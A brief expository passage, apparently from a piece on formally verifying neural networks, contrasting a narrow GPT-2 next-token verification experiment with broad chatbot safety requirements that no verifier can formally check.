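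The requirements differ even more than the sizes. The GPT-2 experiment concerns only the next token after one given text. A requirement on a deployed chatbot, such as never giving dangerous medical advice, covers whole answers to any question a user might type. Nobody has a formula for "dangerous advice" that a verifier could check, and the possible questions don't form a small region around a known input.
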